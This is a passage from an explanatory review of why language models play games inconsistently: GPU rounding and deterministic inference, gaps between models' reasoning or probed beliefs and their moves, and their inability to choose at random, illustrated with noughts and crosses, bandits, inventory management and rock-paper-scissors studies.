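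These are 2024 models, and Atil and colleagues could only guess at what was happening inside the commercial services. The contrast between the logic puzzles and the mathematics will probably hold up better than the exact figures. GPT-4o got nearly all the logic puzzles right, and the models' answers were generally more stable where they were more accurate, at least when the prompt included worked examples. Longer replies were less stable. Games may well show the same pattern, with a model playing an obvious block every time but varying its moves in unclear positions.

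Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect in reasoning models. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Rounding alone therefore made its score about as variable as the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On a test with 500 problems the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, presumably because gains and losses on individual problems mostly cancelled out. But the replies were no more stable, with over 90% of them diverging at some point.

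When Yuan and colleagues repeated the greedy runs with 32-bit numbers, which carry far more digits, the standard deviation on the 30 problems fell to zero, and only 2.2% of the replies to the larger test diverged. They also argue that low precision adds noticeable variation when the temperature is above zero, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 16 sampled runs per problem, the same model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across hardware settings. Random draws alone could produce up to 2.3 points, so any effect of rounding at ordinary temperatures is hard to distinguish from sampling variation.

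*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) calls variation at temperature zero insignificant for models that answer questions about supplied text. Between 1% and 7% of outputs differed in wording, but a second model judged the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. This is consistent with the results on mathematics, because a question whose answer is in the supplied text allows less variation than a long proof does. Game positions also differ in how much variation they allow. None of these studies tested a game, so they give only indirect evidence of how much a model's moves vary at temperature zero.

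### Deterministic modes and their cost

One way to deal with the rounding errors is to compute with more digits, which makes the errors smaller, so near-ties rarely flip. Yuan and colleagues found that doing everything in 32-bit numbers doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it, which needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. Another way is to use batch-invariant kernels, which leave the errors at their original size but make them the same every time.

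Batch invariance also slows inference, because a kernel that can't adapt to the batch size sometimes leaves cores idle. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, but still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

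As of late 2026, anyone who runs an open model can switch on a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of instructions for another widely used open-source program, describes the feature as still in beta and lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. Both are off by default, so a game study that uses this software has deterministic output only if the researchers turned the option on.

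Even with batch-invariant kernels, another laboratory may not get the same moves. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the results of these kernels still depend on the type of GPU, and claims to solve this with kernels restricted to one standard arithmetic operation. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that keep that order fixed.

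Companies that sell access to their models do not guarantee reproducible output. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, guidance from 2023 that has since been archived, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same output for the same seed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that the company's newer interface lacks the setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

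Some recent models don't let the user choose a temperature either, so researchers can't test them at temperature zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts these settings, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 mention requests that set them.

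### When the model itself changes

A deterministic mode does not help if the provider replaces the model between two games. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 records a new model behind the name "chat-latest" and adds that the company will keep updating it, so researchers who test it a few months apart may be testing different models. OpenAI may also make smaller changes to how it runs a model a few times a year. The company's 2023 guidance describes a *system fingerprint* that helps users notice these changes. It is a code in each reply that changes with the server's configuration.

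OpenAI announced the change to "chat-latest", but good evidence about unannounced changes is harder to find. Game studies that rely on a provider's default settings are still vulnerable to them, because a new default could alter how a model plays even if the harness stays the same. One precaution is to replay a fixed set of positions every few days. Random draws make the move counts fluctuate around the same frequencies, while a new model or setting would cause a lasting shift in those frequencies.

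### Two games from one near-tie

Games amplify small differences between runs because each move determines which positions come next. Suppose the model is playing crosses under the earlier noughts and crosses instruction, "win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre", but this time noughts go first and take the centre. There is nothing to win or block, so the instruction allows any free square. Squares 1 and 2 are almost tied in the model's probabilities, and a rounding error determines which one it plays.

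Suppose the model also has a fixed flaw: it never notices a threat on the diagonal through squares 1, 5 and 9. The opponent is a simple program that wins if it can, blocks a threat if there is one, and otherwise takes the lowest-numbered free square.

| Player | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts | 5 | 5 |
| Crosses (model) | 1 | 2 |
| Noughts | 2, threatening 8 | 1, threatening 9 |
| Crosses (model) | 8, a block | 3, missing the threat |
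| Noughts | 3, threatening 7 | 9, and wins |
| Crosses (model) | 7, a block | |
| Noughts | 4, a block | |
| Crosses (model) | 9, and wins | |

After the model's first move, no position can occur in both games, because only game A has a cross on square 1. That cross also hides the flaw, since noughts can no longer complete that diagonal. The model's policy is the same in both games apart from the near-tie on the first move, but someone who records only game A will conclude that the model follows its instruction at every turn, and someone who records only game B will conclude that it ignores the instruction to block.

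Recording more games helps, but it may take many games to find a rare branch. If the model chose square 2 as rarely as "New York City" appeared in the Feynman replies, 8 times in 1,000, a set of 100 games would miss game B about 45% of the time. A deterministic mode could make the flaw harder to find, because the model might then play game A against this opponent every time.

For ordinary benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average and error bars from many sampled runs rather than the result of a single greedy run. In a game, even many runs test only the positions that come up. Since a policy covers every state, a better test is to choose positions in advance, including ones the model seldom reaches by itself, and ask for a move in each of them many times.

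## The view that models work out the right move and play another

Suppose that in the first noughts-and-crosses position, where the instruction requires a block on square 3, the model describes the board correctly, says that noughts threaten the top row, and then plays the centre. A false belief about the board can't explain this move, because the description was right. If the model makes the same mistake on every run at temperature zero, random draws can't explain it either, which leaves the step from reasoning to action as the source of the error.

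*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, attributed poor play to a *knowing-doing gap*. A model may know a lot about a task, or correctly describe the consequences of its behaviour, and still not act on that knowledge.

The way models generate text allows this kind of failure. The working and the move are two parts of one reply, and nothing in the program forces them to agree. If c is the working and a is the move, the probability of the whole reply is

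$$q(c \mid C(s)) \cdot q(a \mid C(s), c),$$

where C(s) is the prompt, as before. On this view c is right, and the fault lies in the second factor, the probability of the move given the working. Correct working should make the right move more probable, but the rest of the text affects that probability too. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, give an example of such an influence. They showed Google's Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards that repeated one button up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, although the history contained a better one. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time.

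### A rule the model can state but does not follow

Their main experiment uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A player faces several buttons, each giving random rewards around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and presses one button per step for 50 steps, trying to collect as much reward as possible. The button with the highest average reward so far is the safe choice, but one the player has hardly tried may be better.

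The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, settles this trade-off by giving each button a score:

$$U(a) = \bar{r}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N(a)}}.$$

Here r̄(a) is the button's average reward so far, N(a) is how many times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player always presses the button with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about a button. The bonus is infinite for an untried button, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

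This makes UCB a convenient choice of intended policy. It specifies an action in every state, except when several buttons are untried, and then any of them will do. It never requires a random choice, so an inability to sample can't cause a knowing-doing gap here, though it may in other games.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score, and act on the result. The model played 64 bandits of 50 steps each. To measure "knowing", the researchers extracted the scores from the model's working and recomputed the true ones. They counted the working as correct if the same button had the highest score in both sets. They did not require exact numbers because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. To measure "doing", they called a press *optimal* if the button had the highest score, *greedy* if it had the highest score only among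 the buttons already tried, and *other* otherwise.

The working was correct 87% of the time. After correct working, the model made the optimal press 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time. (The paper's figures vary a little. Its introduction puts the greedy share at 64%, and its appendix puts correct working at 89%.)

This result is narrower than it sounds because, by definition, a greedy press can only happen while some button is untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best of all, and pressing it counts as optimal. So in every greedy press, UCB required a new button and the model pressed one it had already tried.

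### One step of the bandit in numbers

Schmied and colleagues print one of the model's replies, generated at temperature zero after 11 presses. The model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. The rewards from blue add up to 1.96 and those from green to 5.55. The true score for blue is 1.96/4 + √(2 ln 11 / 4) = 0.49 + 1.09 = 1.58.

| Button | Presses | True average | True score | Score the model wrote |
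|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Each of the others | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

The model got both finite scores wrong but ranked the buttons correctly, with the untried ones highest, which counts as correct working by the researchers' standard. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. It added that the untried buttons had infinite scores, but that green's was "high enough to warrant another try".

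In this reply, the action matches the sentence just before it. The model made its mistake earlier, when it drew the wrong conclusion from the scores. That conclusion is a false statement about the available actions, so the reply also fits the false-belief view under the narrow definition of hallucination given earlier. In a literal slip between reasoning and action, the model would conclude, for example, that it should press red and then answer green.

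The published percentages can't separate these two failures, because the scoring compares the computed scores with the press and ignores the conclusion the model states in between. The distinction matters for fixing the problem. A program that carries out the model's stated conclusion would correct a press that didn't match it, but here it would have pressed green. A program that picks the highest score would have pressed an untried button.

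### What training and forced exploration change

Schmied and colleagues then tried to improve the models with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and chooses a button, and the training makes replies that earned higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters both had lower *regret*, which is the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share of buttons that the smaller model tried fell early in training but ended 12 percentage points higher than it started. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of the smaller model's presses that repeated the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%.

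They applied the same training to noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The smaller model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program, where on average it drew. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the average against the random opponent reached only 0.45.

The paper describes these gains as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they are gains in exploration and reward. It doesn't report a second count, after training, of how often the models worked out the right button and then pressed another. The original count came from the largest model, while the training results come from the two smaller ones. The trained models may act on their reasoning more often, or they may have learned better habits that don't depend on it.

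Forcing the models to explore worked better than any other method in the comparison. A program made the model press every button once at the start and supplied the reason, that the button was still untried. The model then chose for itself, and Gemma 2 27B came close to the performance of UCB. This fits the point about greedy presses, since the program removes exactly the situations in which they can occur. The program also carries out a small part of the stated policy for the model. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the models choose well when they have enough information but are weak at seeking it out, which is a more modest claim than that they generally fail to act on what they know.

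### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Gemma 2 wrote out its working, so the researchers could read what it had computed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied models that answered with only a move and looked for the knowledge in their internal activations. It tested three open models from different families, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, at temperature zero.

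The models played three games with hidden information. In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. All players give a one-word clue, and those who know the word try to identify the player who is bluffing.

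As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. A *linear probe* is a formula, Wh + b, that estimates a fact about the game from h. Sobotka and colleagues fitted W and b on games where they knew the hidden fact, then tested the probe on other games. They took h at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. For comparison, they asked the same models about the hidden fact in words.

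The probes were more accurate than the models' verbal reports in four of five comparisons: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium strategies of a matrix game, a rival's card in poker, and the bluffing player in The Chameleon. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder kind of probe.

A probe might do some of the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a linear formula directly to the information in the prompt. The formula did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium strategies, while the probe did well, so the model must have done some of the computation. The formula was nearly as good as the probe at predicting the opponent's probabilities, however, because those are close to a simple count of past moves.

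### Beliefs that react less and less

The same experiments contain evidence for the false-belief view, because the probed beliefs became less responsive as the games went on. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt states that type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. After one A, a player who began at even odds should give type 2 a probability of 69%. If the player changes the log odds by only half the right amount, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 and the probability rises to only 60%.

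Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between actual changes in belief and those prescribed by Bayes' rule. For probed beliefs, the correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama changed its beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds but increasingly underreacted to new evidence later. A bad move late in a long game may therefore come from an outdated belief, even if the model converts beliefs into moves perfectly.

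### Playing the best reply to the model's own estimate

To isolate the step from belief to action, Sobotka and colleagues computed the move with the highest expected points given the probabilities that the probe had decoded. They compared this move with the model's own in 1,000 matrix games. For all three models, the computed move would have earned more in about 95% of games.

This figure includes small gains as well as large ones. In one of the paper's example games, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns it 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move. Against an opponent who plays each letter half the time, A averages 4.3 points and B averages 8.75. A model that gives B a probability of 0.99 averages about 8.71, so always choosing B counts as an improvement even though it adds only 0.04 points.

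On a scale from random play (0%) to the best possible play (100%), Llama scored 34.4%. Replying to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The gap persisted when the researchers replaced the model's probabilities with its single most probable move.

A player doesn't always need a belief about the opponent. In the example game, B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. If each was drawn independently, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. In those games the model could choose correctly from the table of points alone, so part of Llama's shortfall must come from something other than a failure to convert beliefs about the opponent into moves.

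### A preference for the letter A

One such failure is *action-label bias*, a tendency to choose a move because of its name. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply to its decoded belief, but when B was the best reply, it gave B a much lower probability that varied widely between games. When Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order of the labels, the extra probability stayed with the letter A instead of moving to the option listed first.

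Suppose a model plays A with probability 0.95 when A is right, and B with probability 0.6 when B is right. If each move is right half the time, the model makes the intended move 77.5% of the time, and eight in nine of its errors are playing A instead of B. Someone who knew only the overall rate might think the errors were spread evenly across positions. Swapping the labels and asking again would reveal the bias toward the label A.

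Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably raise the models' points across the three games. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, had the opposite bias, toward B. Models that reasoned before answering mostly lost the bias.

GPT-5.4 mini also had a much smaller gap between belief and action. Its activations are not public, so Sobotka and colleagues compared its play with the best reply to its own verbal estimate. The best reply would have earned more in 8.5% of the games with two actions and 28.1% of the games with three.

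### Does a probe find a belief?

A probe, however, may find information that the model never uses. A model's activations contain traces of much of its prompt, and a probe is a formula fitted to the right answers, so it can pick up anything that correlates with them. If the model never used the information, it would be misleading to say that it knew the opponent's strategy and ignored it.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of an internal belief doesn't assume the model uses it. They define an internal belief as the estimate a linear probe can recover just before the move. The model's own components also begin by applying linear formulas to the activations the probe reads, so the information is available to the next step of computation. If the model still plays badly, they count that as a gap between belief and action, whatever the cause. A failure to pass the information to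 the part that selects the move would be one such cause, so they don't regard it as a rival explanation. They add that the comparison of points doesn't depend on how the model uses the probed information, and that the models also fell short of their own verbal estimates.

A more direct test of whether the models use the probed information added the probe's direction to their activations, in effect pushing the model towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices towards those it made against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. The models seem to use the information to some extent in the matrix games, but not reliably.

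The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the name of this view suggests. It shows that the information needed for a better move was available and that the model didn't make full use of it. A count of the moves in the prompt would have estimated the opponent's probabilities, which the 95% result relies on, almost as well as the probe did. The finding is then that models make poor use of evidence in the prompt. The comparison with verbal estimates is better evidence that models fail to act on what they know, because the model itself produces those estimates.

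### A reference player with the same information

A reference player that sees hidden facts can't show why a model did worse, because the model may have lacked those facts. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares the model with a reference player that gets the same observations. The model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions change during that time: demand, the supplier's condition, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality, and whether a canal is open. Each week the model reads a page of noisy figures, explains what it believes is happening, and places an order. The score is the total cost, which includes $20 for every unit that customers wanted and the importer didn't have.

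The reference player uses Bayes' rule to keep exact probabilities for each of the six hidden conditions. Every week it samples about 200 possible futures from those probabilities and takes the action that is cheapest on average across them. A much simpler player marks the bottom of the scale. It orders enough each week to bring stock up to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. The skill score is

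$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}},$$

where C is total cost. In one scenario the simple player spent $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan ran each of four models once through 50 scenarios at temperature zero. A grading model read the weekly explanations and recorded which problems they named.

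| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most problems, typically within a week, but two of them did worse on average than a player that detected nothing. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures are "concentrated in control, not state estimation", meaning in how the models act rather than in what they detect. They do not give the percentage of the loss due to each, and it can't be calculated from their measurements.

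A model can identify a problem correctly and still misjudge how it will develop. If it reports congestion at the port but expects it to clear next week, it will order the wrong amount, and the benchmark will record a correct diagnosis followed by a costly action. Deb and Krishnan also disclose that the reference player uses the simulation's true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that congestion continues for another week, while the models get only a description in words. Some of the loss that seems to come from bad actions may therefore come from bad forecasts. Running the reference player's decision procedure on each model's own probabilities would separate the two, much as Sobotka and colleagues did with their decoded beliefs.

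The study also measures how often stock ran out in weeks when the model had correctly named a problem. In the scenarios with long disruptions, stock ran out in 34% to 43% of those weeks. But over all scenarios, every model ran out more often in problem weeks that it had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severe problems being both easier to notice and harder to survive. A shortage can also result from an order placed several weeks earlier, so the measure doesn't show how often models fail to act on a correct diagnosis.

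In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested, ran out of stock, and then ordered nothing because it already had 104 units in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion it had just described. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reacted to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight and ordering 80 units, when 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. Claude made its mistake in working out what the congestion implied, and its decision to order nothing followed from its written reason, as Gemma's choice of green had followed from its stated conclusion.

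GPT-5.4 never inspected a shipment in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality failures, even though it named the problem. Skipping the inspection may often have been sensible, because an inspection costs $40 and reworking a defective unit costs $15. Even at the worst quality level, about 6% of units are defective, so a shipment of 20 would contain about one defective unit.

### Good moves from bad reasoning

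*GAMEBoT* (2025) is a benchmark that scores models' intermediate reasoning in games as well as their moves. It describes the converse of the knowing-doing gap, in which a winning move can follow from nonsensical reasoning. In the noughts-and-crosses position, a model might falsely claim that crosses are about to win on the top row and play square 3 to complete the line. It would still have made the block that the instruction requires.

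The other studies contain milder cases. Sobotka and colleagues made the opponent's type harder to infer by describing the two types only through their tables of points. The probes were then at their least accurate, yet Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than when the prompt stated each type's probabilities. They suggest that the model may have responded directly to the past moves and the points, without working out the type. Schmied and colleagues trained a model on the choices of the UCB rule with no reasoning attached, and it did about as well as UCB, so a model can evidently follow a policy without writing out the reasons for it.

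Good results therefore can't show that a model's reasoning was sound, and counting only failures makes the connection between reasoning and action look worse than it is. Suppose the reasoning is right on 80 of 100 moves, and the model plays the intended move on 60 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. That is 75% of the time in both cases. The reasoning in this example has no bearing on the move, even though the 20 failures after right reasoning look like a knowing-doing gap. To detect this, a study has to report how often the model plays the intended move after wrong reasoning as well as after right reasoning.

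## The view that models cannot choose at random when the policy requires it

The UCB rule in the button experiment gives a single button at almost every step, so a player who has worked out the scores only has to press it. Under a mixed policy, the player works out a set of probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors, and then still has to choose a throw at random with those probabilities. On this view, models fail at that last step. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, propose this failure as one possible cause of the knowing-doing gap.

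### Why a predictable player loses at rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who knows these probabilities can find a *best response*, the reply with the highest average score. Always playing paper averages r − s, always playing scissors averages p − r, and always playing rock averages s − p. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a reply that wins on average. They are all zero only when r, p and s are each 1/3.

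If both players throw each option a third of the time, neither can gain by changing. A pair of policies that are best responses to each other is a *Nash equilibrium*. *Exploitability* measures how much a player's policy offers to an opponent who knows it. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, give a general definition, which for a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss comes down to

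$$e(\pi) = \max_{b}\, u(b, \pi),$$

where u(b, π) is the average score of policy b against policy π. Equal thirds have an exploitability of 0, and always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1. The earlier player with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is at 0.3.

Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors protects a player from losing on average, but it also averages zero against someone who always throws rock, whom paper would beat every time. The equilibrium mixture depends on the payoffs. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, and a player who throws equal thirds loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always throws rock. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used payoffs with this equilibrium in a tournament among six models, because in the ordinary game a player who has found the equilibrium looks the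 same as one who just spreads throws evenly.

### One random value per request

Gu and colleagues tested random choice outside games. They asked models to sample one value from a stated distribution and repeated the request 1,024 times, without showing the models their earlier answers. The distributions included the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, an even spread over the numbers between 0 and 1, and a bell curve. They tested models from Google's Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families.

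For the digits they used a chi-square test, which compares how often each value appeared, O, with how often it should have appeared, E:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

In 1,024 requests, each digit should appear about 102 times. If 7 appears 150 times, that digit alone adds 22 to the chi-square statistic, and fair draws produce a total above 16.9 less than 5% of the time. Continuous distributions need the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative curves of the samples and the target. In both tests, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the samples don't follow the target distribution.

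Every p-value in the main comparison was close to zero. For the digits, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for three of the four models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, and about 10⁻²³⁵ for Qwen3-32B. The largest p-value in the comparison was about 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve. The larger and newer models failed as clearly as the smaller ones.

Some of the biases resemble human ones. The models favoured values near the middle of a range, as well as 7 and 42, which Gu and colleagues attribute to how often those numbers occur in training text. Other biases depended on the order of the list. Asked to pick from left, right, up, down and fire, a model favoured "up". When the list was rearranged as up, down, left, right and fire, it favoured "left" and "right", so the third item did well both times. Llama's preference for the letter A, by contrast, stayed with the label when the order changed,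 so researchers looking for such biases have to vary both the labels and their order.

### Random tokens and random actions

The program that runs a language model already draws tokens at random, but this doesn't ensure that the model's moves follow the intended probabilities. A conventional game-playing program computes a probability for each action, and separate code draws one. To choose evenly in rock-paper-scissors, a language model would instead have to set its token probabilities so that the replies meaning "rock" add up to exactly 1/3. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" start with the same token, so a later token decides between them. A reasoning model may choose its move anywhere in its working, so the move may already be fixed by the time the model writes its answer.

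The models fail even when each action is a single token. Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning, asked for a digit, and read the first token's probabilities directly. They did the same with the base version of each model.

| Model | Most probable digit | Least probable digit | Total variation distance from equal tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 4, at 13.6% | 9, at 5.7% | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B, reasoning version | 3, at 69.4% | 1, at 0.02% | 0.65 |

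The last column, calculated from their figures, is more informative than the p-values, which measure how certain a bias is, not how large. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between versions. Gu and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training may make the problem much worse. This is plausible, since those stages reward a model for giving the best answer, and a request for a random digit has none. But two small models are not much evidence for a general rule.

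The figures for the reasoning version also show why raising the temperature doesn't help. Digit 3 is about 3,500 times as probable as digit 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of that ratio, which leaves digit 3 59 times as probable. At a temperature of 10, it would still be more than twice as probable, and thousands of tokens that aren't digits would also have gained probability.

Gu and colleagues varied one setting at a time on Qwen3 models, trying temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. For the even distributions, the p-values stayed near zero throughout. For the bell curve, the highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. The models also failed the test at temperatures between 2.5 and 10, where they often did not put their answer in the required format.

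Models failed to choose at random with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning, the models described the target distribution correctly but then picked a favourite answer. A printed summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes calling an internal random number generator, which the model doesn't have, and getting 3, but the model's answer was 8. This looks like a literal mismatch between reasoning and action, which the button experiment did not show. However, Google shows only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text may contain a step that explains the 8.

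### A patrol that neglects one server

Gu and colleagues also built a small game to show what such a bias costs. A security agent chooses one of four servers, A to D, to inspect. An attacker who has watched the agent then attacks one server and succeeds if the agent isn't inspecting it. If the agent inspects server i with probability p_i, the attacker should pick the server with the lowest probability, and succeeds with probability

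$$1 - \min_i p_i.$$

Four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 1/4, so the attacker can succeed at least 75% of the time by targeting the server least likely to be inspected. Inspecting each server with equal probability holds the attacker to exactly 75%.

The models were prompted to select each server with equal probability and told that an adaptive attacker would exploit them otherwise. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attacker targeting it would succeed 96.6% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 99.9%, or about one inspection of the server they inspected least in the whole run.

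The damage depends more on the lowest inspection probability than on how uneven the inspections are overall. If an agent is supposed to inspect four servers equally often but inspects one 70% of the time and the others 10% each, its total variation distance from the intended policy is 0.45, and an attacker who targets one of the rarely inspected servers succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent instead divides its inspections equally among three servers and never inspects the fourth, the distance falls to 0.25, but an attacker who targets the fourth server always succeeds.

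The attacker can notice a neglected server in far fewer than 1,024 observations. A fair patrol would miss at least one server in 20 inspections only about 1.3% of the time, so a gap that long is a strong hint of neglect. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a related game, similarly found that an opponent can use relatively few observations to choose actions that earn more than the equilibrium payoff.

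### Telling a model to be random

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, play each other at rock-paper-scissors. In the one-shot version, they ran 100 games per prompt at a temperature of 1, with no record of earlier games. Three of the prompts differed only in their wording about randomness. The last column below is calculated from the shares of throws.

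| Instruction | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score of an opponent who always throws paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 75% | 10% | 16% | 0.59 |
| *Randomly* choose one | 90% | 7% | 4% | 0.86 |
| Randomly choose one; randomising is optimal | 87% | 4% | 10% | 0.77 |

Including the word "randomly" in the prompt made the model's choices more predictable. The order of the options affected its choices somewhat, but rock was the most common choice under every prompt, including those that listed paper or scissors first.

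In the repeated version, each player saw the full history of moves and scores. Averaged over all the prompts, rock fell from 77% of throws to 40%, while paper rose to 43% and scissors stayed low at 17%. The improvement did not build up over longer matches. In matches of 1,000 rounds with one prompt, rock made up 77% of throws in the first 100 rounds and averaged 89% in the rest. The two players tied 80% of the time and won 92 and 104 rounds, compared with about 333 each under random play.

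A shared bias toward rock explains the ties more simply than Vidler and Walsh's suggestion that the models had learned to avoid losing and settled for a stalemate. Two players who independently throw rock 89% of the time and paper 11% will tie about 80% of the time, and the observed rate in those later rounds was 81%. The scoring also gave the models no reason to prefer a tie to a loss, since both scored 0.

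### Showing the model its own past choices

A player who can see that it has thrown rock too often can correct the imbalance. Gu and colleagues tested whether models can do this by adding all the earlier samples to each new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro then produced the ten digits in roughly equal numbers but still failed on the bell curve, and Qwen3 models did poorly even on the digits. Showing only the most recent sample made the results worse, and Gemini jumped back and forth between 7 and the digits 1 and 2.

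The counts are even, but each digit depends on the ones before it. Gu and colleagues found negative correlations between each sample and those up to ten places earlier, meaning that the model tended to move away from recent values. In one history they print, the first ten digits (4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 0, 7) include every digit once, and so do the next ten. Fair draws would produce two such sets in a row about once in 7.6 million attempts. An opponent who kept count could have predicted the last digit of each set with certainty.

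When asked for all 1,024 values in one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro often got the overall proportions about right, but in some replies it kept repeating the same ten digits in the same order. It also lost count and sometimes wrote more than 10,000 values. The first value of each reply was still biased, which matters to anyone who uses only that value.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* looks for patterns in play by classifying each throw as a repeat of the last one, the throw that would beat it, or the throw that would lose to it. *Do Language Models Mix?* reports that models that could see their past choices alternated, filled quotas or stayed with one option instead of drawing independently each time.

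### Supplying the randomness from outside

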